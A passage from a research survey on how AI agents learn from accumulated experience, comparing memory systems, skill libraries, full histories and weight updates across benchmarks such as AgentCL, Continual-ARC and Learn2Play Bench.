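The researchers then tried to reduce the damage with Selective Experience Use, a filter between an agent's memory and its model. Before each task, the filter uses an extra call to the model to compare the retrieved material with the task. It then keeps the material unchanged, replaces it with a short summary or drops it. The filter does not alter the memory, so material dropped for one task remains available for the next.

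Forgetting fell in all 12 comparisons when the filter was added to HippoRAG-v2, AWM and AutoSkill, by between 0.5 and 16.84 points. Forward transfer rose in ten comparisons and the average score rose in eight. These tests used only 20 of the 50 sequences in each condition. AutoSkill's average score on BigCodeBench fell by 2.18 points after helpful histories and 3.32 after harmful ones, so the filter probably removed some skills that the agent needed.

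The large reductions in forgetting overstate the filter's benefit. After harmful histories on BigCodeBench, AWM's forgetting fell by 13.07 points with the filter, but its forward transfer rose by only 1.73. AWM forgot less mainly because it had gained 12 points less from the warm-up. Forward transfer is the better guide to whether the filter helped on later probes, and by that measure it usually did, though by less than 5 points in all but one case.

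### AgentCL and streams built for reuse

*PATH-Bench* infers how tasks are related from their measured effects. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the relation into the tasks. In its "compositional" streams, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, which "naive" streams don't guarantee. The benchmark was released in June 2026 and covers coding, online research and language reasoning.

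The coding tasks follow a format from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024), in which a model solves a base problem and then a harder problem that uses the solution. For example, the base problem might be to sort a list of dates, and the harder one to find the longest gap between them. An agent that keeps its first program should have an advantage on the second problem.

Shu and colleagues also built a memory system, MemProbe, to study how design choices affect learning. It filters out experience that seems unreliable, then stores past interactions, general insights and skills. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of MemProbe and six other memory methods, as listed on Wizwand's page of collected benchmark results, *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*. ReAct is an agent without memory.

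| Method | Compositional stream | Naive stream |
|---|---|---|
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| ReAct | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

On the naive stream, no memory method beat ReAct, and most scores were within a few points of each other. On the compositional stream, four memory methods beat ReAct, and MemProbe led by almost 22 points. Testing only on the naive stream could therefore hide these systems' ability to learn. AWM moved in the opposite direction, so even a stream with plenty of reusable material doesn't help an agent that saves the wrong parts of it.

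The compositional stream makes learning unusually easy to detect, because the agent only has to find one useful earlier solution. Wizwand also lists two runs labelled "self-invoking", which scored 60.4% and 59.0%. The label suggests the original format, where the model sees the base problem along with the harder one. If so, the best memory systems did about as well as a model that was given the relevant earlier problem. Finding an earlier solution is useful, but it is a narrower skill than working out a general rule from many tasks.

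The contrast was similar on BrowseComp+, where an agent answers research questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Wizwand's *Complex Task Solving* lists a best score of 90% on the compositional stream and 55% on the naive one. The page gives no scores without memory, so some of that gap could come from easier questions in the compositional stream.

The order of the stream again affected the ranking on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. On the naive stream, MemProbe had the highest success rate, at 66.7%, followed by ReAct at 64.4% (Wizwand, *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*). Shu and colleagues also used a block stream, which presumably keeps tasks of the same kind together. On that stream, MemProbe came last at 60.0%, while ExpRAG, ReMem and ReAct tied at 64.4% (Wizwand, *Agent task performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Block Stream*).

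### AgentStream and feedback from the agent itself

Users of a deployed agent may switch between unrelated kinds of work and rarely tell it whether an answer was right. To approximate this, *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks: AppWorld, BFCL, BrowseComp-Plus, HLE, SWE-bench Verified and Tau2. The tasks include using phone-style apps, answering expert academic questions and fixing software.

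The tasks come from six benchmarks and are arranged in three ways. In the isolated stream, the agent has a separate memory for each benchmark. In the sequential stream, it works through the benchmarks one after another with a single memory. In the interleaved stream, it also has a single memory, but tasks from all the benchmarks arrive in mixed order. The agent never receives a mark or a correct answer, so it has to judge its attempts from the results of its actions, such as an error message, and from its own reflection.

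Yan and colleagues tested five learning methods with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using three shuffled task orders for each combination of method and model. ACE adds its lessons directly to the prompt. A-Mem, ReasoningBank and AutoSkill store notes or skills and retrieve a few for each task. The fifth method, which the paper calls Harness, revises the agent's instructions, skills and memories together. The table shows the average gain over the same model without memory, in percentage points.

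| | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods and models | +1.37 | +0.75 | +0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| ACE | +2.28 | +2.26 | −1.26 |
| Harness method | +1.91 | −0.86 | +1.01 |
| A-Mem | +1.93 | +1.71 | +2.22 |
| ReasoningBank | +0.78 | +0.46 | +1.79 |
| AutoSkill | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.72 |

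The gains are small, and the differences between the streams are even smaller. Yan and colleagues conclude that interleaved streams generally work better than sequential ones, which surprised them because they had expected mixing to cause the most interference. Their evidence is that the interleaved stream scored higher in 10 of 15 combinations of model and method. If each comparison were a coin toss, the interleaved stream would score higher in at least 10 of them about 15% of the time.

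The design happens to show how much the scores vary by chance. AppWorld always comes first in the sequential stream, so an agent starts it with an empty memory, as in the isolated stream. The tasks are also in the same order. The two AppWorld scores should therefore match, but even after averaging three runs they differ by 1.4 points on average and by up to 2.4. Averaging over six benchmarks reduces this noise, but not enough to make a difference of 0.15 points meaningful.

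The drop for ACE is more convincing. ACE gained 2.28 points in the isolated stream but lost 1.26 in the interleaved one, which was its worst stream with all three models. Yan and colleagues explain that ACE puts lessons from every kind of work into the prompt, whereas a retrieval system can leave most of them out. Similarly, Philip and colleagues found that a shared history helped little until a model sorted the tasks into separate memories.

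Yan and colleagues also argue that weak models cannot benefit from experience, because most of what they store comes from failed attempts. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score without memory, 45.8%, and lost accuracy on average in every stream. But its low score is largely due to HLE, the academic test, where it answered one question out of 50 correctly while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26. Such a large gap may come from the harness. Yan and colleagues caution that their ranking of the models applies only to their own set-up.

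GPT-5.4's one clear success was with A-Mem in the interleaved stream, where its average score rose by 4.6 points, but this result is uncertain too. Nearly all of the gain came from Tau2, a set of customer-support conversations, where its score rose from 50% to 76% with a standard deviation of almost 22 points between runs.

### Are engineered histories realistic?

The large effects in *PATH-Bench* and AgentCL come from task streams designed to produce them, and such streams may be rare in practice. If a third of all tasks are harmful to a particular later task, a random history of 100 tasks would almost never contain 70 harmful ones. The five tasks immediately before the later task would all be harmful only about once in 243 times.

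*PATH-Bench*'s own data support this objection. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash randomly chosen examples instead of helpful or harmful ones, its score rose by only 0.1 to 3.9 points. The narrow range of scores in *EASE* also suggests that shuffling similar tasks usually makes little difference.

In a random stream, some experience helps and some harms, so a small average effect does not show that experience has no influence, or which experience was responsible. AgentCL's naive stream shares this weakness with Asawa and colleagues' AIME example, but comparing it with the compositional stream removes the weakness. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) demonstrates the value of such control with a stream of code repairs. It kept the stored skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. That change alone determined whether a skill that was useful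 for one kind of repair raised or lowered overall performance.

Real work can also come in long runs of related tasks, as when a programmer spends two weeks on one project and then moves to another. These runs could affect an agent's performance, since a block of only five tasks moved some agents' scores by more than ten points in *PATH-Bench*'s switching experiment.

Whether grouping related tasks helps depends on the agent. In *LifeMem* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 44.13 with related tasks grouped and 39.63 with tasks shuffled, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp fell from 48.02 to 44.34. Holding back new experience until five examples of the same kind had arrived recovered 45% of the loss from shuffling for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In *Speculate with Memory*, however, grouped tasks produced the lowest ALFWorld score and shuffled tasks the highest, possibly because grouping left the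 early memory with too little variety.

Task order can also help agents by accident. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined earlier experiments that presented tasks in order of their ID numbers. Lower-numbered tasks tended to be easier, so the agents worked roughly from easy to hard. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, agents with memory often performed worse than an agent without it, which showed that the original order had made the memory methods look more reliable than they were.

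Engineered histories are therefore well suited to finding what can damage an agent's memory, but their scores do not predict how much damage to expect in deployment. Predicting that would also require knowing how often harmful sequences of tasks occur. Researchers could estimate this from the logs of deployed agents, but none of these papers does so.

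## Do agents get better at new tasks or only at tasks they have seen?

Counting the verified electronics purchases in a database may help an agent with later tasks in three ways. It may remember the answer, which helps only if the user asks the same question again. It may remember a rule, such as what the column vrf means, and apply it to new questions about the same database. Or it may get better at exploring databases in general, including ones it has never seen.

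A rising score on a task stream can come from any of these. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), a benchmark released in November, tests them separately.

### A stream of returning puzzles

The benchmark uses puzzles from ARC, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver works out a hidden rule from example pairs of input and output grids made of coloured cells, then applies the rule to another grid. One rule, for example, enlarges every cell into a block. The puzzles require no knowledge of SQL, software or any other field, so a gain is less likely to come from skills the model already had.

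The main stream has 25 rules and 200 puzzles, eight for each rule. At most four rules are active at a time. Each rule appears for a few puzzles, goes dormant and returns later, and new rules appear throughout the first half of the stream. The median gap before a rule returns is 5 puzzles, but the longest is 141. A program generates a new grid every time, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The agent sees a label that identifies the rule, so it doesn't have to recognise a familiar kind of problem on its own.

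For each puzzle, the agent can make up to eight wrong attempts and request up to eight demonstrations. Each wrong attempt or demonstration uses one point from a budget of 16. After an attempt, the agent learns only whether its answer was right. If it solves a puzzle after three demonstrations and one wrong answer, it has used 4 points, or 25% of the budget. An unsolved puzzle counts as using all 16 points.

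After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent's accumulated state, so nothing it learns on one test puzzle carries over to the next. They then give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The first has four new puzzles for each of the stream's 25 rules and measures whether the agent remembers those rules. The second uses 100 rules that never appeared in the stream. Notes about particular old rules don't help there, so an agent can improve only by getting better at solving puzzles in general.

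### The share learned

To measure learning during the stream, Lenton and colleagues calculate the share learned:

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

Here $U$ is the average percentage of the budget that the agent uses, and $U_0$ is the percentage it uses in a stateless run. $U^*$ is the percentage the same agent would use with perfect memory. It would use as much as in the stateless run when it first meets each rule, and nothing when the rule returns.

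Suppose each rule appears three times, and an agent uses 60% of its budget with its memory wiped before every puzzle. With perfect memory, only the first of the three meetings would cost anything, so it would use 20%. If the agent actually uses 48%, then

$$L = \frac{60-48}{60-20} = 0.3$$

It has made 30% of the savings that memory could provide. An agent that remembers nothing scores 0, and one whose memory makes it worse scores below 0. Unlike the normalised gain of Asawa and colleagues, this measure doesn't require the agent to know anything before its first encounter. It is still demanding, because it assumes that an agent can master a rule after one encounter, even if it failed that puzzle.

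On the two final tests, the researchers instead report the share of the stateless cost that the agent saves, $(U_0 - U)/U_0$. This share can't realistically reach 1 on unfamiliar rules, because even an excellent solver usually needs a demonstration to learn the rule.

### Caching demonstrations beat taking notes

Most of the experiments use two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash. In the simplest method, the software saves every demonstration the model requests and shows it again, without a new request, whenever the rule returns. Another method, the program library, is a small skill library in which the model writes a Python program for each rule. If the program reproduces the demonstrations, the software saves it and runs it first the next time the rule appears.

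The other methods use prime-agent, an agent harness with code tools and a store for notes. Each puzzle starts a new conversation, so the agent can keep only what it writes down. Some runs add expert guidance, which tells the agent to write, check, save and reuse a program for each rule. The last method updates Qwen3.5-9B's weights through training during the stream.

The table shows the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

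| Model and method | Share learned | Saved on seen rules | Saved on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, cached demonstrations | 0.31 [0.19 to 0.45] | 0.37 [0.26 to 0.51] | −0.01 [−0.05 to 0.03] |
| Qwen, program library | 0.43 [0.25 to 0.64] | 0.65 [0.46 to 0.86] | 0.03 [−0.02 to 0.09] |
| Qwen, own notes | −0.02 [−0.09 to 0.04] | −0.01 [−0.04 to 0.03] | −0.01 [−0.05 to 0.03] |
| Qwen, own notes with guidance | 0.05 [−0.06 to 0.16] | 0.03 [−0.08 to 0.13] | −0.01 [−0.05 to 0.03] |
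| Qwen, weight training | 0.43 [0.33 to 0.54] | 0.57 [0.48 to 0.67] | 0.29 [0.23 to 0.35] |
| GLM, cached demonstrations | 0.41 [0.29 to 0.53] | 0.44 [0.34 to 0.57] | −0.02 [−0.11 to 0.06] |
| GLM, program library | 0.68 [0.49 to 0.87] | 0.81 [0.59 to 1.00] | 0.05 [−0.06 to 0.14] |
| GLM, own notes | 0.12 [−0.16 to 0.36] | 0.12 [−0.03 to 0.27] | 0.00 [−0.11 to 0.10] |
| GLM, own notes with guidance | 0.62 [0.49 to 0.75] | 0.74 [0.64 to 0.84] | 0.07 [−0.02 to 0.16] |

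With both GLM and Qwen, an agent that took its own notes saved less than software that replayed old demonstrations. Guidance made a large difference for GLM but not for Qwen, which often failed to produce a valid action.

Only weight training clearly helped on unseen rules, though GLM's own notes may have helped a little. When Lenton and colleagues ran the stream three times from scratch and repeated the tests many times, the notes saved 0.25 [0.17, 0.33] on seen rules and 0.08 [0.03, 0.12] on unseen ones. GLM had less room to improve than Qwen, since it solved 94% of the unseen puzzles with or without its notes, while Qwen solved only about 16%. Qwen's failure to benefit from notes is therefore stronger evidence that notes don't help on unseen rules.

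### Why the notes saved so little

GLM did write useful notes. By the end of the stream it had saved 106, including a description of every rule, but the harness showed it at most six at the start of each puzzle and selected them before the puzzle's rule was known. On 154 puzzles, the rule was one GLM had already described, but the right note appeared on only 40 of them. GLM used 10.6% of the budget on those 40 puzzles and 23.7% on the other 114, about as much as it used on returning rules when it had no memory.

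Lenton and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses. The next table gives the share saved on seen rules at high reasoning effort. In the second condition, the agent received a message after every puzzle asking it to save anything that might help later. In the third, it received the expert guidance.

| Harness | As shipped | Asked to save | Expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | −0.05 [−0.17 to 0.04] | 0.42 [0.29 to 0.55] | 0.72 [0.63 to 0.82] |
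| Hermes | 0.03 [−0.05 to 0.10] | 0.18 [−0.01 to 0.39] | 0.62 [0.45 to 0.81] |
| OpenClaw | −0.04 [−0.12 to 0.03] | 0.07 [−0.02 to 0.17] | 0.64 [0.44 to 0.82] |

The harnesses as shipped failed for different reasons. In prime-agent, a note disappears with the session unless the agent marks it as global. The instructions explained this, but GPT-6 Luna never marked a note as global in 600 sessions. Hermes loaded its saved skills on almost every return, but they mostly held general advice on how to approach a puzzle. In OpenClaw, a scheduled process moves a memory into permanent storage only after the agent has retrieved it several times through different searches, and no memory ever qualified.

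Asking OpenClaw to save notes didn't solve its problem. At high effort it wrote 84 notes, 50 of them named after a specific puzzle rule, but it opened the matching note on only 1 of 131 returns. The expert guidance worked because it told the agent where to look as well as what to save. This shows that the harnesses can carry a rule from one puzzle to another, but not that the agents can judge for themselves what to keep, since the guidance gave them a method the researchers already knew would work.

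The set-up may have made the harnesses look somewhat worse. OpenClaw's memory search could not reach the service it needed in the runs as shipped, and some of prime-agent's built-in functions failed to load. Fixing these problems in smaller follow-up runs made no difference beyond chance. The researchers also closed the conversation after every puzzle, so agents could not learn from the full history. When they tried one long conversation instead, the transcript preserved knowledge of returning rules, but that knowledge was lost whenever the harness shortened the history.

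Knowing which task a note belongs to also matters outside puzzles. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* reports that, in a stream of code-repair tasks, retrieving skills only for the family of repairs they came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of 27 shuffled streams, this method beat a shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the agent with shared memory did slightly worse than the one that never updated its memory.

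### Notes about building blocks

Notes might still help with unseen rules if they recorded the many operations that ARC rules share, such as shifting an object or filling cells. The program that generates the stream builds all its rules from a library of 160 functions, so an agent that extracted these operations from old puzzles could reuse them on new ones.

Lenton and colleagues told GLM to keep a library of small, general functions and build each solution from them. By the end, GLM had stored 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs only called one function that contained the entire solution. Only one function appeared in more than one program. The library produced no clear saving on unseen rules (−0.04 [−0.16, 0.07]).

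Giving GLM the actual functions behind the stream's rules did not help either. It used them in fewer than one in ten puzzles and mostly wrote its programs in ordinary Python. A library of functions also can't replace the demonstrations, which made up most of GLM's cost on unseen puzzles. The experiment puts an upper bound on how much such notes could have helped GLM on this test, but a model that is worse at programming might benefit more from the same library.

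### Training on a teacher's replies

The successful weight training uses DAgger, an imitation method from 2011. Qwen plays the stream as usual, and each time it has to act, the researchers also collect a reply from GLM, the stronger model, for the same situation. They then train Qwen to reproduce GLM's replies, which teaches it to recover from its own mistakes. The training leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts an adapter, a much smaller set of weights added to the model. After each puzzle, training continues on all the games so far, and Qwen soon starts using the improved adapter.

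Before training, Qwen solved between 13 and 26 of the 100 unseen puzzles each time it took the test, compared with between 47 and 52 afterwards. It did not measurably forget the rules that had been dormant longest, which is expected when training keeps replaying old games.

Some of this improvement came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen performed better without prime-agent, solving about 32 unseen puzzles in a simple loop with no tools and using about 73% of the budget. The trained model used 60%, which is about 17% less than the simple loop, whereas it saved 29% compared with its own stateless run. Training also passed on some instructions that only the teacher saw. When untrained Qwen received those instructions directly, it saved 0.09 [0.05, 0.14], much less than the trained model.

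The larger limitation is that GLM, the teacher, could already solve nearly all the unseen puzzles, so training may have transferred its ability to Qwen rather than created a new one from experience. Lenton and colleagues also tried training Qwen only on whether it solved each puzzle, but it solved too few to keep improving. Their main result therefore shows that a small model can generalise from a short stream when a better solver corrects it, but not that an agent can do so alone.

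The researchers gave the text-based methods the same teacher, GLM, which played the entire stream and wrote notes for Qwen. The notes saved 0.34 [0.26, 0.42] on seen rules and nothing on unseen ones. They then put everything GLM had stored, about 89,000 tokens, directly into Qwen's context window. The saving on seen rules rose to 0.64 [0.55, 0.72], roughly equal to weight training, but on unseen rules it was only 0.02 [−0.03, 0.07].

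This is the paper's best evidence that notes and training do different things, although the two did not carry the same information. The notes described particular rules, while the training examples contained 21.3 million tokens of GLM's replies and reasoning, 162 times what Qwen's context window could hold. Training also cost far more than writing a few files. It took about 263 GPU-hours, which the researchers price at $1,182, plus $71 for the teacher's replies.

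### Learning from several users

A deployed agent may learn from many people at once. To test this, Lenton and colleagues gave two or four users separate streams, each with its own 25 rules. All the users shared one adapter, so Qwen could learn from everyone's puzzles, but the adapter could change only between rounds.

| Users | Rules in the streams | Share learned | Saved on seen rules | Saved on unseen rules |
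|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Adding a second user's data improved performance on unseen rules, but adding data from two more users brought no further improvement. The researchers suspected that their training procedure was stopping too early to use all the extra data. When they retrained the model from scratch on all the data from the four-user stream, the saving on unseen rules rose to 0.46 [0.40, 0.53]. Retraining on the data from one or two users made no real difference.

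Adding users increased both the number of rules and the number of training examples, so the experiment can't show which helped. It did not test agents that take their own notes for several users. It did test cached demonstrations and program libraries with two and four users, but neither produced measurable savings on unseen rules. Sharing one memory also raises a privacy problem that abstract puzzles cannot test, since something the agent learns from one person could appear in its work for another.

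### Weight updates without a stronger teacher

In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on its own mistakes without a stronger teacher. When the agent fails a task, it reviews what went wrong and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. Training on these examples takes about a minute and a half and produces an adapter of about 85 MB. The system keeps each lesson in a separate adapter. When the agent later fails another task, the system can load the adapter whose original task was most similar to the new one.

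With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised success on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and other tools, from 38.8% to 55.8%. Putting the same reflections into the context window instead scored 10.3 points lower. But in this comparison the agent trains on a question it has just failed and then tries it again, so the comparison mostly measures how well the agent corrects known mistakes.

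In one test of transfer, an agent used 28 adapters made from failures on the easiest GAIA questions to answer 86 harder questions it had not seen. Without further training, its success rate rose from 40.7% to 51.2%. An agent given two attempts without adapters reached 43%, so extra attempts probably explain only a small part of the gain. In another test, three adapters from one category of office tasks raised success in a different category from 75.0% to 87.5%, but the difference was only three tasks out of 24.

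These results make it less likely that learning through weight updates always needs a stronger teacher. They are weaker evidence that the agent became better at solving tasks, because the system always makes its first attempt with the unchanged model and loads an adapter only after it learns that the attempt failed. The adapters therefore improve only the second attempt, whereas in Continual-ARC, Qwen used its new adapter from the start.

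### Stronger models and harder puzzles

The Continual-ARC results come from small models and artificial puzzles, which limits how far they apply. Lenton and colleagues ran early tests with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, on streams from the two later, harder editions of ARC. On ARC-AGI-2, the share learned was 0.04 [−0.09, 0.16] with the model's own notes, 0.35 [0.22, 0.48] with cached demonstrations, and 0.66 [0.47, 0.83] with notes with expert guidance. None of the methods saved a measurable amount on unseen rules.

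The weakness of unguided notes therefore extends beyond small models. But Kimi was effectively running at its lowest reasoning setting, and other frontier models may choose better notes. The researchers did not train any weights on these harder streams. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, also shows that gains from a good harness can be mistaken for learning. Kimi solved 65.8% of the levels in prime-agent but only 25.8% without it, and wiping its notes before every level did not change the higher score.

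### Unfamiliar games in Learn2Play Bench

Results are more favourable when the games have longer episodes and the models are stronger. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games written with hidden and often counterintuitive rules, so that models could not rely on what they knew from training. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. The agent chooses from a list of actions, reads what happens and gets a score at the end.

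The agent plays most games five times and the five hardest ones ten times, keeping its experience between attempts. Ten games are identical every time, so the agent can improve by repeating a sequence of actions that worked. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change but the underlying rule stays the same. In the game Poisoner, for example, the agent serves dishes to a king whose tastes never change, but each attempt has a new menu. GPT-5 Mini repeatedly served the first dish on the list. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out which flavours mattered.

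To separate the two kinds of learning, Li and colleagues also had agents play the ten changing games with the changes turned off, so that every attempt was the same. The table gives the average improvement per attempt, in points, over ten attempts. The peak score is from all 20 games, on a scale where 100 is the best known result. The agents in the first seven rows use the OpenCode harness.

| Agent | Peak score | Improvement, same version | Improvement, new versions |
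|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 81.8 | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.3 | 2.51 | 2.71 |

On average, the seven models in OpenCode improved about two-thirds as much on new versions as on a repeated one. Agents therefore learned rules as well as sequences of actions. The three models with the lowest peak scores lost the most when the versions changed. Sonnet 5 improved fastest when repeating the same version, but less than half as fast when the versions changed. In a separate set-up, Opus 5 with no memory between attempts got slightly worse over time in both conditions, so the later versions were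 probably not just easier. The smaller differences between models may be noise, because each result is based on three trials per game and has no published margin of error.

The agents could learn rules in Learn2Play Bench partly because they kept access to their earlier attempts. In Continual-ARC, each puzzle began a new conversation and the agent had to decide in advance what to save. But Learn2Play Bench has no equivalent of Continual-ARC's test on unseen rules. A new menu for the same king is like a new grid for a familiar ARC rule. Li and colleagues did not test whether playing many games makes an agent faster at learning another one.

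The harness also had a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak score was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, a bigger gap than between many of the models. The newest models in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reached 80.1 and 76.2 in OpenCode.

Li and colleagues also recruited college students, with 21 to 30 playing each game. The best players' peak scores averaged 84.3 across the games, higher than any agent's, and the researchers conclude that top humans explore more widely. But picking the best of more than twenty people gives humans a large advantage over agents with three trials. The average across all participants was 43.6, lower than every agent's score except that of GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

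Agents sometimes stopped exploring because of what they had written down. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried a single combination of two mid-level gems, which failed. Its method, EvoTest, rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt, and the new instructions included a rule never to combine gems of that level or the next one up. At least one of the forbidden combinations would have worked. The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of its last three attempts.

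## Do memory systems and skill libraries beat keeping the full history?

In the gem game, the agent saw one combination fail and wrote a rule against a whole class of combinations. A plain record of the attempt would have contained only the one failure. People who build memory for agents disagree about whether agents should distil their experience into general rules.

The argument for distilling an agent's history into notes, skills or summaries is that the full record takes a lot of compute to read and most of it never matters again. But the agent then has to guess what will matter before it knows the next task. Kumar (2026) argues in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that most memory systems lose useful information because they compress experience when they store it. An agent that keeps its full log can wait until it has a question and then search for what it needs.

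Full-history learning is one way to use the raw record. Another is for the harness to keep the whole record in a file and for the agent to look up the parts it needs. The file can be far longer than any context window, but the agent has to be good at searching it.

### Cost, and tests that measure recall

Distilled memory can use far less context than the full history. Microsoft's *Memora* describes a system that stores detailed memories but finds them through short abstractions and cues. Microsoft reports that it outperformed Mem0, ordinary retrieval and a model with the full context on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, another test of memory for long conversations, while using up to 98% fewer context tokens.

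*Evo-Memory* and *MemoryArena* (2026) test how well a memory guides the agent's later actions, not just how well it recalls information. AgentCL reports results for two methods from *Evo-Memory*. ExpRAG retrieves similar past attempts, while ReMem also has the agent revise its memory as it works. ExpRAG did better on the compositional coding stream and ReMem on the naive one, so revising the memory had no consistent advantage.

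Kumar, writing for the company Hatchery, reports that an agent with search and SQL queries over its own log matches or beats specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, full history also did at least as well as the dedicated systems. But theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found "zero performance benefit" on software tasks from letting agents search their past sessions, provided they had other context. theahura's company had built a product around such transcripts, so the result went against its interests. This may be because a software project's code already preserves the useful results of earlier work.

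### Adding a skill library to the history

In *ContinualSkillBench*, released in August 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested what a skill library adds when the agent also keeps its history. The benchmark has five streams of 100 tasks, covering law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. They took the tasks from existing test sets and ordered them roughly from easy to hard, using a language model to judge which tasks might prepare an agent for others. The finance stream, for example, starts with calculations and ends with strategic decisions.

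For each task, the agent reads its current skills, does the work and sees an evaluator's feedback. It can then write or revise a skill. The independent runs carry nothing over between tasks, while the sequential runs keep both the history and the skills.

The three models tested were GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026. Sequential runs scored higher in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. The average improvement was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16%.

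Guan and colleagues tested how much of this came from the skills by running the two newer models on three domains with the same history and feedback, but without letting them write skills. The table shows average scores on the tasks where every set-up produced a valid output.

| Model and domain | Independent | Full history | Full history and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
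| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finance | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

Skills raised the score in three rows and lowered it in the other three. The agents with skills also kept their history, so the experiment shows that adding skills to the history helps little on average. It doesn't show how well an agent would do with skills alone, which a builder needs to know once the history no longer fits in the context window.

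The type of task made more difference. On questions with a short, exact answer, the agents with skills did better in five of the six rows and tied in the sixth. On tasks that a program checks, for instance by inspecting a file, they did at least as well in five of the six. But on open-ended tasks, where a language model grades the answer against a list of criteria, agents with only the full history scored higher in five of the six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help with fixed procedures and strict output requirements, but tie the agent too closely to old solutions on open-ended tasks.

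These differences are consistent but small. Judging from the published scores, the five leads on exact answers amount to about seven extra correct answers out of 158. Having any experience at all mattered far more on some questions. On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 without its history and 0.857 with it, whether or not it could write skills. Opus 4.7 scored 0.750 on the same questions without any history, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have been learning mainly how to present its answers.

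GPT-4o built a larger skill library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often, apparently because many were tied to a single task. *SkillLearnBench* (April 2026), which tests methods of writing skills on 100 instances of 20 tasks, found that agent-written skills still fall short of human-written ones. This suggests that the weakness is in how agents write skills, not in the idea of storing them.

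### Anthropic's case for curated memory

In November 2026, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) argued more broadly for curation. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, describes a memory with several layers. The bottom layer is the logs of past sessions. The next is notes that the agent writes while working, followed by a wiki of linked pages arranged by topic. The top layer is a short text that the harness loads into every new session.

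Anthropic calls the process that maintains these layers "dreaming" and launched it as a product feature in May 2026. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and curates what the agent keeps. Dreaming lets an agent reconsider what was worth saving after a session ends, when it can compare its memories with the log.

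Part of the evidence comes from the video game Pokémon Red, where players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 memory files and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) gives the total size of the files as about 978,000 characters for Sonnet 3.7 and 43,400 for Fable 5.

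Sonnet made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered, and many soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable recorded plans, routes and rules it had worked out, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money or position.

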